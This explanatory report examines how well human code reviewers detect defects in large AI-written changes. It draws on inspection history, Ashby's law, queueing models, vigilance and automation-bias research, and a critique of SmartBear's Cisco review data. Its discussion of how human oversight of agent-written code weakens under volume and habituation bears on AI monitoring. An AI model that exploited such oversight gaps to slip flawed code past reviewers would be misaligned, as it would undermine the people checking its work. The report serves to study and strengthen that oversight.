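# Human Code Review and Defect Detection in Large AI-Generated Changes

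## What code review is and how its results are measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it is merged into a project's shared code. The practice grew out of formal inspection meetings at IBM in the 1970s and is now routine in companies and open-source projects. Among other things, reviewers look for defects (errors that make a program behave wrongly), including vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker can exploit). AI systems now write a large part of the code under review, often in larger and more frequent changes, so people who rely on review have reason to ask how many of the defects in these changes human reviewers find.

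### From submission to merge

Programmers on a shared project each work on their own copy of the code. To propose a change, a programmer submits a pull request (PR) for review. Meta calls this a diff. The usual measure of a PR's size is changed lines, the number of lines the author added, edited or deleted. Merging a PR adds its changes to the shared code, and a revert is a later change that undoes them.

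*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the review process at Google in detail, drawing on logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016, interviews with 12 developers and a survey of 44. A change's author first looks it over in Critique, Google's in-house review tool, along with any problems flagged by automatic analysers, then sends it to one or more reviewers. A reviewer sees what the change adds and removes, and attaches comments to particular lines. Some comments require action and others are only remarks. The author responds by editing the code or arguing back, and uploads a new version, which the reviewer can compare with any earlier one. Once they have settled the comments, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" (looks good to me) and the author can merge it.

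The median change at Google touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review was completed in under four hours. More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of resolving comments, and most drew no comments beyond the approval. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Google strongly encouraged its engineers to keep changes small, so these figures describe review under rather favourable conditions.

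Code review follows much the same sequence elsewhere, though the rules differ. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the common PR cycle, in which the author or a tool picks the reviewers, who comment and then accept the change, reject it or wait for another version. Google requires an approval before a change enters the codebase. CodeFlow, Microsoft's review tool when Sadowski and colleagues wrote, let authors submit changes without approval.

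### The inspection meeting and what replaced it

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the much slower procedure from which modern code review developed. IBM applied it to designs as well as finished code. A good team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each member studied the material alone, at about 125 lines an hour for code, and then the team went through it together at about 150 lines an hour. One member, usually the coder, explained the logic to the others and covered every branch at least once. The moderator recorded each error with its type and severity, and the team moved on without trying to solve it. The coder fixed the errors afterwards and the moderator checked the fixes. If the fixes affected more than five percent of the material, the team inspected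 all of it again.

Fagan advised against sessions longer than two hours, because a team's ability to find errors declined after that and recovered only after the team had done other work for a while. At his rates, a session covers about 300 lines. An entire inspection of systems code took 90 to 100 person-hours.

Few organisations were willing to spend that much effort on every change. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites an earlier estimate that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. The paper describes modern code review as informal and tool-based, and the participants don't have to meet or work at the same time. Unlike in Fagan's procedure, nobody sets the reading pace or assigns roles, and no moderator confirms that someone looked at every branch.

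Modern review also dropped the classified list of errors that an inspection produced. It ends with a conversation and an approval, so researchers have to work out from the comments how many defects the reviewer found.

### What review is for

Most review comments are about things other than defects. Bacchelli and Bird observed 17 Microsoft developers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the comments were about defects, and those mainly concerned small, low-level logic errors. People also got better solutions, knowledge of one another's code, and some awareness of what the rest of the team was doing from review.

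At Google, finding bugs was a secondary goal of code review from the start. An early employee who helped introduce review told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand, and that it was great if reviewers also found bugs. Only 2 of the 44 developers in the Google survey said that comments on their latest change had found a bug. *Critique*, a later account of Google's review tool by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, still gives readability and maintainability as the main goal.

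Review also assigns responsibility. Google wants approval from someone who owns the code being changed, so at least one person besides the author is on record as approving it. This purpose has become more prominent as machines write more of the code. Newman and colleagues note that OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, an open-source operating system, now require human review of every PR, both citing security and the need for human responsibility.

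A review that reports no defects may still have been worth doing. But reviewers catch bugs only part of the time, which matters to a company that relies on review to keep bugs out of its product.

Code review is one of several ways to catch defects. Automated tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what the tests' authors expected. Static analysis examines code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. Google's static analysis system had 110 analysers in 2018 and displayed their findings to reviewers beside the human comments. After the merge, many companies use staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first and engineers watch for failures before releasing it to everyone. Tests miss cases that nobody thought of, and staged release is good at exposing crashes but not vulnerabilities that no attacker has tried yet. A human reader can in principle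 notice either, or see that the code solves the wrong problem. Because these checks overlap with review, it is hard to tell how much reviewers contributed when few failures reach users.

### Separating the measures

For example, a PR with 200 changed lines might contain 10 defects. One reviewer reads it in half an hour and reports 4 of them. Of the other 6, 2 cause trouble for users months later.

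| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of the defects present in a change that reviewers find | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Defect density | Defects that reviewers report per thousand lines reviewed (kLOC) | 4 in 0.2 kLOC, or 20 per kLOC |
| Inspection rate | Lines that a reviewer reads per hour | 400 |
| Escaped defects | Defects that someone finds only after the merge | 2 so far |

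People often treat defect density and detection rate as the same thing, but density depends on both the reviewer's skill and attention and the quality of the code. If a 200-line PR contains 4 defects and its reviewer reports all of them, the density is 20 per kLOC and the detection rate is 100%. If the PR contained more defects and the reviewer still reported only 4, the density would be the same but the detection rate would be lower. In a well-known set of records from Cisco, density falls as changes get larger. This could happen because reviewers miss more in large changes or because large changes have fewer defects per line.

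A second group of measures describes a whole collection of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used three of them to follow one software company over 28 months. Human review coverage is the share of changes that at least one person other than the author reviewed. A substantive review includes at least one comment written by a person, and a silent approval is an approval from a person who left no comment. All three come straight from a review tool's logs, so they are reliable and easy to collect. They show that a review took place, but little about how carefully anyone read the change. A reviewer may study a 24-line change for ten minutes, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, and most reviews at Google looked like this from the outside. A rise in silent approvals is worrying mainly when the changes are also getting larger.

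### Why the detection rate is usually unknown

Fagan defined the detection rate in 1976, calling it error detection efficiency. It is the number of errors an inspection finds as a percentage of the total errors in the product before inspection. The errors found are easy to count, but calculating the total requires knowing about the errors the inspectors missed.

Fagan estimated the total number of errors by waiting for later testing and use to reveal those that inspection had missed. In an eight-module program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and later testing found 8 more. Acceptance testing and six months of use then turned up none, so he calculated that inspections had caught 38 out of 46, or 82%. This method counts only the errors that somebody eventually finds, so errors that stay hidden always push the estimate up. In the 200-line example, it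 would give 4 out of 6, or 67%, when the true rate is 40%. Fagan also used the usual detection rate to estimate how many errors remained after an inspection. For example, if inspections usually catch half of the errors and one has just found 10, then about 10 remain. This works only where the usual rate is already known and holds steady from one module to the next.

One better method is to give reviewers a change whose defects the experimenter already knows, because she planted them or studied the code beforehand, but this makes the setting artificial. Another is to start from bugs that people fixed later and trace them back to the change that introduced them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used this second method in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* to build a test for automated reviewers. They took the lines that each fix altered and looked up which earlier PR had last touched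 them. However, that PR may only have tidied the lines. Yang and colleagues kept the dozen strongest matches from each repository, 1,168 in all, and had an AI model check whether the blamed lines had really introduced the bug, which left 736. Tracing also misses bugs that nobody has reported yet.

### The substitutes

Most studies of working teams therefore use something else that the logs contain.

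Yang and colleagues argue that the number of review comments is a poor measure of the defects in a change, because many comments are nitpicks that authors accept for social reasons, and reviewers overlook valid problems. Comment counts also vary with factors that have little to do with defects, such as the author's experience. At Google, developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues suspect that reviewers have fewer questions once an author knows the code. If a team hired many beginners, its comment count would therefore rise even if its reviewers were no more thorough.

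The merge rate, the share of pull requests that end in a merge, is an even weaker measure. He et al. point out that the standard for merging changes when review becomes lenient or automated. A steady merge rate could mean that the code is as good as before or that fewer people are checking it.

Reverts happen after the merge, so they can reflect problems that appear once the code is in use. But a revert requires someone to notice the problem, connect it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. Many defects are never reverted, and a vulnerability may go unnoticed for years. Reverts also come later than the changes they undo. When output grows fast, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, a month with many new PRs will show a low share of reverts partly because nobody has had time to find the faults. Follow-up fixes, another common proxy,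 have most of the same problems. He and colleagues say that merge, revert and follow-up-fix rates miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They take stable rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

### Who writes the code now

Early AI coding tools suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. A coding agent is an AI system that takes an engineer's description of a task, writes and runs the code, and submits a finished PR with little step-by-step direction. A review agent reads a change and reports problems in it.

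There is no single reliable figure for how much code AI now writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects public statements in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put the AI-written share of their new code at 75% or more. These figures are the companies' own, and all three sell AI coding tools. The mid-sized business-software firm that He and colleagues studied labelled close to 90% of its PRs as AI-authored by April 2026, up from almost none at the start of 2024. The researchers could not see how staff applied the label, and the firm paid for unlimited AI use, so they regard their results as nearer an upper bound than an average. The firm's figure is also a share of PRs rather than a share of code, and the two can differ. In this report, an AI-authored change means one that AI wrote wholly or mostly, as labelled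 by the study being discussed.

An engineer who asks an agent for a change and submits the result counts as its author, even if she has barely looked at it. The reviewer may then be the first person to read the code, whereas he was at least the second when engineers wrote the code themselves. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers do in either situation concerns mistakes, not changes that a person or system wrote to deceive a reviewer.

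## The theory of limited reviewer capacity

Reviewers have limited time and can take in only so much code per hour, so it seems that more defects will get past them as agents submit more code. The most general argument of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of a table, then R sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and R tries to get the same outcome every time. Ashby considered tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so R has to change columns to keep the outcome the same when D changes rows. If D has nine moves and R has three, R can't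 limit the results to fewer than three different outcomes, because each column gives a particular outcome in at most one row. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's.

Ashby's word for the number of different possibilities is variety. If V stands for the logarithm of variety, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

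So a regulator needs a wider range of responses to narrow the range of outcomes further. As Ashby put it, "variety can destroy variety". He stressed that this is a fact about rectangular tables and does not depend on experiment, so no new machine could get round it.

In code review, the rows are the changes an author might submit, R is the reviewer, and the outcome is the state of the shared code afterwards. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has two moves, or one bit of variety. If an agent could submit any of 1,024 different changes, or ten bits, the outcomes would have at least nine bits, or 512 different results, and the reviewer would have almost no control over the code.

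### What a filter has to tell apart

This application of the law is wrong because Ashby's result assumes that no outcome repeats within a column. A rejection leaves the shared code as it was, whatever the author submitted, so the "reject" column holds the same outcome in all 1,024 rows. Ashby also showed that if each outcome appears k times in a column, the lower limit on V(outcomes) drops by log k.

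Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, includes a similar term for buffering, which is anything that dampens disturbances without action from the regulator. People often quote the law as saying that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, but Heylighen and Joslyn point out that this stronger form "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons.

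Ashby described a regulator, which he called a vetoer, that works somewhat like a reviewer. It keeps the machine it is attached to from settling while its input signal is bad, and lets the machine settle once the signal is good. An author who keeps revising a PR until the reviewer approves it is in much the same position as that machine.

Someone who can only approve or veto needs very few possible responses, but Ashby's construction assumes that the signal they act on is correct. Most of a code reviewer's job is getting that signal right. If one change in ten contains a serious defect, learning whether a particular change contains one provides less than half a bit of information on average, but finding out may take an hour of reading.

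A reviewer is limited by how much she can take in. Ashby argued that a regulator can't regulate better than its capacity as a channel of communication allows, and one of his examples is a driver looking through a rain-covered windscreen. A reviewer's channel is her reading. If she has three hours a week for it, as developers at Google did, and reads at the 125 lines an hour of Fagan's inspectors, she gets through 375 lines a week, or about 15 changes of Google's median size.

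The number of lines is only a rough guide to how much a reviewer has to take in. Ashby argued that the variety of disturbances makes a system hard to regulate, not its size. An agent that renames a variable in 400 files produces an enormous PR with very little to judge, whereas a ten-line change to a login check can be wrong in dozens of ways.

When a regulator's capacity is fixed, one option is to lower the standard for an acceptable outcome. Otherwise, Ashby thought, the only hope is to discover a constraint that makes the real possibilities fewer than they first appeared. Software engineers build constraints on purpose. A type checker rejects a program that supplies a date where a price is required, so no reviewer has to look for that mistake. A small interface lets one part of a program call another in only a few ways, which limits the damage that changes inside either part can do to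 the other. Tests rule out the failures they check for. Ashby also noted that someone who repeatedly faces the same disturbances can build a machine to deal with them, as engineers do when they write a test that runs on every PR.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the reliability and cost of agent-written software, lists similar checks for high-risk changes: independent static analysis, tests written by people as well as by AI, security checks, review by the code's owner and a staged release. These checks help most when they are independent of the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misunderstood the task and then wrote the tests, the tests will probably pass anyway. The paper also questions what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. It rejects having a person read every line, because agents could then deliver code only as fast as people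 can read it.

Ashby's law implies that if reading time and constraints stay the same while authors submit a wider variety of changes, reviewers will control less of what goes into the codebase. It does not prove that human review must fail at some volume of code.

### Counting what gets through

A simple formula gives a sense of the numbers:

Escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

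Coverage here means human review coverage. Reviewers catch a defect only if someone reviews the change and finds the defect, so the share of defects they catch is coverage times detection rate. The formula counts every defect that gets past review, including those nobody ever finds. It assumes that every change is merged and that authors fix whatever reviewers report.

| Input | Before | After | Status |
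|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,100 | The 3.1-fold growth is measured; 1,000 is a round number |
| Defects per change | 0.1 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Human review coverage | 0.89 | 0.68 | Measured |
| Detection rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Escaped defects | 55.5 | About 205 | Calculated |

The measured figures come from the company that He and colleagues studied. With these inputs, 3.1 times as many changes lead to 3.7 times as many escaped defects. Most of the increase comes from volume, since about 172 defects would escape from 3,100 changes even if coverage stayed at 0.89. But at the lower coverage, 99 defects would escape in changes that nobody read, even if reviewers found every defect in the changes they did read.

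The totals depend heavily on the assumed inputs. If changes also doubled in size and defects rose in proportion to lines, each change would contain 0.2 defects and about 409 defects would escape. If agents wrote cleaner code than people, the total could fall, but defects per change would have to drop from 0.1 to about 0.027 to bring it back to 55.5. The formula also assumes that unreviewed changes contain as many defects as reviewed ones did before review. A team that skips review only for trivial changes would therefore let fewer defects escape than the formula predicts.

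The example leaves out automated review, which grew from about 19% of PRs to 84% at the same company. If automated reviews were spread evenly over the changes that people read and those they didn't, the tools would have had to catch about 92% of the defects that human reviewers missed to bring the later total down to the earlier one. That rate would be hard to reach, but tools that caught half of those defects would still make a large difference.

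The number of escaped defects per hundred changes rises much less, from 5.6 to 6.6. A crude measure such as the share of PRs that are reverts could easily miss an increase that small, so the flat revert rates at this company are compatible with a large rise in the total number of defects reaching users.

### Waiting, or reading less

The formula keeps the detection rate at 0.5 no matter how busy the reviewers are. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a reason to doubt that the rate stays constant.

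The simplest model has one reviewer, who reads changes one at a time in order of arrival. Changes arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are very long. Her utilisation, ρ, is the share of her available reviewing time that she spends reviewing. If nine hours of reviews arrive for every ten hours she sets aside, ρ is 0.9. On average, there are ρ/(1 − ρ) changes ahead of a new arrival, including the one she is reading, and each takes one average review time to clear, so the mean wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) average review times.

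At a utilisation of 0.45 the wait is about 0.8 review-times, and at 0.9 it is 9. If reviews take half an hour, doubling the load makes the wait eleven times as long, from 25 minutes to four and a half hours. If the reviewer's utilisation had started at 0.55, doubling it would have taken it above 1, and the queue would have kept growing for as long as the load lasted.

The load per reviewer doubled at the company in the example, but nobody measured its reviewers' utilisation, and 0.45 is only an illustration. The model also doesn't account for reviewers giving more time to review when the queue builds up, which most of them can do because they spend the bulk of their week on other work.

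Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for work in which AI writes a draft and a person checks it:

Mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean time per task

Here c² measures how much task times vary, and is their variance divided by the square of their mean. In the simplest model c² is 1, so the middle factor equals 1.

In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, a person checks the draft for half an hour but misses an error in 15% of drafts, which then need rework later. The average task now takes 0.85 hours, but the variation in task time (c²) rises from 0.10 to 1.25 because some repairs are long. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the wait is about five hours without AI and three with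 it, because people working by hand are near full capacity. A faster first draft can therefore lengthen or shorten the queue, depending on how much spare capacity the team has and how often errors come back.

Bartolucci and Vivo then work out how a sensible reviewer would respond to a queue. She can often tell roughly how risky a draft is, for example because the task is unusual or the calculations are missing. Checking it reduces the risk but delays the drafts behind it. In their model she checks a draft only when the probability of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the harm from the delay that her checking causes, κ is how quickly her checking finds errors, and K is the harm from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so she checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each.

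When risky drafts become more common in the worked case, the chance of error above which a reviewer checks a draft rises from 11% to 33%. Under the formula, a draft with a 30% chance of error gets about half an hour of checking before the shift and none after it. The reviewer lets more errors through because she is weighing the time checking takes against the errors it would catch, not because she is careless. In practice she might check even less than the formula predicts, since users bear much of the harm from an escaped defect while she hears about delays from her colleagues. These results are theoretical, with illustrative numbers and no field data.

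*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes dropping mandatory human review and having agents verify changes, a more radical response to the same bottleneck. It argues that people who must approve code faster than they can read it give only the appearance of assurance. That is a fair criticism of an overloaded review process, but whether agents are a better check depends on how many defects they find, which we can't infer from the length of the queue.

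### Attention and trust

Reviewers may also get worse at noticing defects without deciding to read less. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock face in regular steps, and report the occasional double step. After about half an hour they missed more of the double steps. Psychologists call this loss of vigilance. It suggests that a reviewer will do worse towards the end of a long session, and so will read a 2,000-line PR less well than twenty PRs of 100 lines spread over a fortnight.

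The decline in detection over time should be weaker for reading code than for watching a pointer, because reviewers set their own pace and can go back to a defect they missed. Fagan reported that an inspection team's performance declined after about two hours. Industrial records show fewer reported defects per line in long sessions, but this could also be because long sessions cover different code.

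In laboratory searches modelled on X-ray screening of luggage, people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Searchers who almost never find anything learn that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and they tend to stop looking sooner.

If this carries over to code, the detection rate will fall as the code improves. Suppose the agents in the earlier example improved until each change contained 0.05 defects. The 205 escaped defects would halve to about 102 if reviewers still found half of the defects in the code they read, but 123 would escape if the greater rarity of defects cut their detection rate to 0.3. Vulnerabilities are rarer than ordinary bugs, so the effect should be stronger for them. For the same reason, an experiment with a defect in every change will probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work. These are extrapolations from other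 kinds of search, though, and code reviewers, unlike luggage screeners, read for several purposes at once.

The best-known work on over-reliance is Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), about industrial plants in which operators supervise automatic controls. Bainbridge pointed out that designers leave people to watch a process in which little happens, which the vigilance experiments had shown they do badly. Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong, but they lose the skill to do so because the machine normally does the work. Bodkin and colleagues apply this to AI-written code, and fear that people who no longer write or read much code will lose the ability to oversee it. Some programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) expect the same, though another thinks that reviewing AI-written PRs sharpens the eye for subtle bugs. There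 is some experimental evidence for a loss of skill. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The experiments were about learning a library, so their bearing on review is indirect.

Later researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept what an automatic system reports without checking it. Reviewers with this bias would look less carefully at code an agent wrote, or at code a review agent has already passed. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. This is one reason to put a named person on record for each approval.

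Most of this evidence is from outside software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes its extension of Bainbridge's work on plants to code review as an analogy, and its own evidence on automation bias under time pressure comes from pathologists. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey-based paper, lists reviewers' automation bias and fatigue among the questions that still need study. Yang and colleagues do cite one controlled study of expert developers, in which AI-written reviews changed where the developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

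*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to field evidence. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs on GitHub in 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time a PR waited for its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The PRs hadn't become smaller, and approvals of human-written PRs in the same repositories fell over the same months.

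Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, meaning that reviewers got used to approving agents' code and inspected it less. They argue that if reviewers had learned that the code was good, they would have approved more of it while inspecting it as closely as before. This argument is unconvincing, because in Bartolucci and Vivo's model a reviewer who correctly judges a draft to be safer spends less time on it, and better code also gives her less to comment on. The agents' code may have improved, since all four agents with enough reviews to compare received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. Their results show that reviewers became more lenient towards agents, but not whether that leniency was a mistake.

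Reviewers may not know that they have approved a defect, since they find out only if it comes to light. Ashby showed that a regulator guided only by its own errors can never be perfect, because the better it does, the less information it receives. He thought this kind of control was often good enough in practice, because small errors can warn of large ones. A team uses it when it relaxes its reviews until minor bugs appear and then tightens them. This can work for common faults that users notice quickly, but not for vulnerabilities.

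## Industrial records of review size, speed and session length

Many teams tell reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. These limits come mainly from records that SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, collected at Cisco over ten months ending in May 2006. They fit the idea that attention fades, and people often quote them as if they were facts about the human brain.

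### The Cisco study

SmartBear summarised the study in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Fifty developers on three continents, working on Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing product, reviewed every change before it went into the shared code, for a total of 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. They used SmartBear's own review tool, Code Collaborator, which recorded the number of lines and the time people spent. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side, and clicked on a line to comment or to log a defect with its type and severity. The developer who wrote the change fixed the defects and uploaded the code again, and could check it in only when every reviewer agreed that no defects remained.

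SmartBear's analysts didn't fully trust the defect log, so they picked 300 of the reviews at random and read the discussions to count the defects, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's summary of the Cisco chapter in SmartBear's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. This definition is broad enough that a misleading code comment and a crash would each count as one defect. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that reviewers often find a problem in a code comment or ask for a better one.

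Reviewers found 32 defects per kLOC on average, but 61% of the sampled reviews found none. In the remaining reviews, about 117, the density ranged from 10 to 130 per kLOC. Density was highest in reviews of fewer than 200 lines, often several times the average, and fell steeply above that. SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* puts the density at almost zero beyond 400 lines.

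| Limit | SmartBear's advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200–400 lines at a time | Density falls steeply above 200 lines |
| Speed | Under 300–500 lines an hour | Density was below average in 87% of cases above 450 lines an hour |
| Time | 60–90 minutes | The size limit divided by the speed limit, and other research on concentration |

SmartBear had a commercial interest in the study. Its web page *Best Practices for Code Review*, which repeats the rules, ends by offering a free trial of the tool, and SmartBear also displays Cisco's endorsement of the product. Jack Ganssle, a consultant who reviewed the book, noted that it promotes the product but keeps the sales material to the last chapter. The size limit doesn't obviously favour Code Collaborator over any other tool, but SmartBear also claims that its reviews found just as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time, which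 does favour its product. Nobody at Cisco carried out formal inspections alongside the tool-based reviews, so SmartBear had to compare its figures with those from other people's studies.

Later accounts have also overstated the finding. Atlassian's *code review best practices* credits the limit to Cisco and adds that reviewers find most bugs in the first 200 lines, which is a claim about where the bugs are. A 2020 blog post about review studies is titled *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs*. The Cisco analysts counted the defects reviewers reported, so their figures can't prove anything about the bugs users later encountered.

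### What a falling curve can mean

SmartBear concludes from the curve that reviewers become less able to find defects beyond 400 lines, although its white paper defines density as the number of defects found, "not how many there are".

SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. Suppose a reviewer finds defects at that rate and always stops after an hour. She finds 15 in a 200-line change, or 75 per kLOC, and 15 in a 1,000-line change, or 15 per kLOC. The density of defects found falls by 80%, although she was equally alert in both reviews. The share of defects she caught depends on how many each change contained.

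| | 200 lines | 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found in an hour | 15 | 15 |
| Defect density | 75 per kLOC | 15 per kLOC |
| Detection rate if the code has 100 defects per kLOC | 15 of 20, or 75% | 15 of 100, or 15% |
| Detection rate if each change has 20 defects | 15 of 20, or 75% | 15 of 20, or 75% |

If defects rise in proportion to lines, the reviewer misses far more in the large change, but only because she ran out of time. She would need five hours to do as well as she did on the small one, so splitting the change into five PRs would help only if the team also spent five hours reviewing them. If both changes contain 20 defects, her detection rate hasn't fallen, even though the density curve is the same as in the first case.

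SmartBear's own figures weakly support the time explanation. According to the blogger's summary, the number of defects found per hour didn't depend on the size of the review, and 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 an hour. But most of the sampled reviews found no defects, so the figure of 15 to 20 an hour looks more like a ceiling than a constant rate.

Part of the curve in SmartBear's graph may come from arithmetic, because the graph plots defects per line against the number of lines. If every review reported exactly one defect, the density would be 50 defects per kLOC for a 20-line change, 5 for a 200-line change and 1 for a 1,000-line change. Those points would fall steeply and then flatten out near zero, much like SmartBear's.

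Large changes also tend to contain different kinds of code. Mark McLoughlin (2013) raised this on the mailing list of OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project, when another developer posted SmartBear's advice. He noted that the study accounted for long but simple patches, such as renamings, only by excluding changes of more than 10,000 lines. Suppose that a PR contains 900 lines of renaming and 100 lines of new logic with 5 defects, all of which the reviewer finds. The defect density is 5 per kLOC. If the author had submitted the new logic separately and the reviewer had found the same 5 defects, the density would have been 50. McLoughlin preferred a rule of one logical change per patch to any limit on lines.

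The totals strengthen his objection. Dividing 3.2 million lines by 2,500 reviews gives 1,280 lines per review, more than three times SmartBear's maximum. Either a small number of very large changes made up much of the total, or the count included unchanged code around the edits. In *Code review study*, Buffington (2013) replied to McLoughlin that he couldn't find the underlying data or the definition of a line of code. MacIver (2016), a programmer who examined the evidence on his blog, was unsure whether a 200-line limit meant lines added or the length of the whole diff. A team that applies the limit to its own changed lines therefore can't be sure it is counting lines the way SmartBear did.

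Reviewers may also be stricter with some changes than others. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that managers give risky code to their best people, and that reviewers then point out every little thing. If risky changes are often small, as seems likely for fixes to core modules, they would raise the defect density of small reviews even if reviewers read large changes just as well.

The difficulty is clearest in SmartBear's analysis of what it calls author preparation. In about 15% of the reviews, the author added notes to guide the reviewers beforehand. These reviews never found more than 30 defects per kLOC, and most often found none. SmartBear considered whether the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or whether the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. It read a sample of the reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and commenting on other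 parts of the code, and concluded that the authors had fixed the mistakes themselves.

That may well be right, though the blogger who summarised the chapter found the other explanation more convincing. The blogger also wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in lines the author had annotated. But it means SmartBear took low defect density as a sign of good code when the author had prepared the change, and as a sign of bad reviewing when the change was large.

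SmartBear also claims that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should uncover 70–90% of the defects. The Cisco figures can't support this, because they include only the defects that reviewers found. That range includes Fagan's 82%, which came from much slower inspections.

The detection rate probably falls with size in ordinary work, since few reviewers spend ten times as long on a change ten times as big. But the Cisco study can't show how fast it falls, and it gives little reason to think that 400 lines is a threshold.

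### Speed and the one-hour limit

SmartBear's evidence against fast reading has a similar problem. Reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour mostly reported fewer defects per line, but reviewers also read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer defects. Finding defects slows a review too, because the reviewer has to stop and describe each one. If each took four minutes to write up and discuss, 15 would fill an hour. SmartBear also suspects that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour isn't really looking at the code, which is hard to dispute.

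The records also showed that reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the same code, and that the size of a change was a poor guide to how fast people would read it. Comparing reviewers of the same code would in principle test how speed affects what they find better than the curve does, because only the speed differs. SmartBear's summary doesn't compare what the fast and slow reviewers found.

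The time limit has even less evidence behind it. SmartBear's article derives it by dividing a maximum of 400 lines per sitting by a maximum of 400 lines an hour, which gives one hour. It adds that concentration is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, and cites this agreement as evidence that the whole study is credible.

*A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, part of Cohen's chapter in the 2010 book *Making Software*, claims more directly that reviewers find a defect about every ten minutes until roughly the 60-minute mark, after which the rate drops suddenly. That is six defects an hour, not 15, so the figure probably describes different code or a different definition of a defect. The drop is also hard to reconcile with SmartBear's report that defects per hour did not vary with review size, because large reviews should take longer and so include more of the unproductive time.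 Both could be true if few reviews at Cisco lasted much more than an hour, but then the Cisco records contain little evidence about what happens after an hour.

The rate of finding defects can also drop for reasons other than fatigue. A reviewer who has spent an hour on 300 lines has usually found the easy defects, and the remaining ones take longer to find even if she isn't tired. Separating the two effects would require giving a tired reviewer new code or giving a rested reviewer the same code.

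### Records that include the defects reviewers missed

Better evidence on speed comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a training method in which programmers write a series of small programs and log their time and every defect they find. They review their own design and code before compiling and testing. Because they also log the defects found in compiling and testing, researchers can estimate what share the reviews caught, which the Cisco data do not allow.

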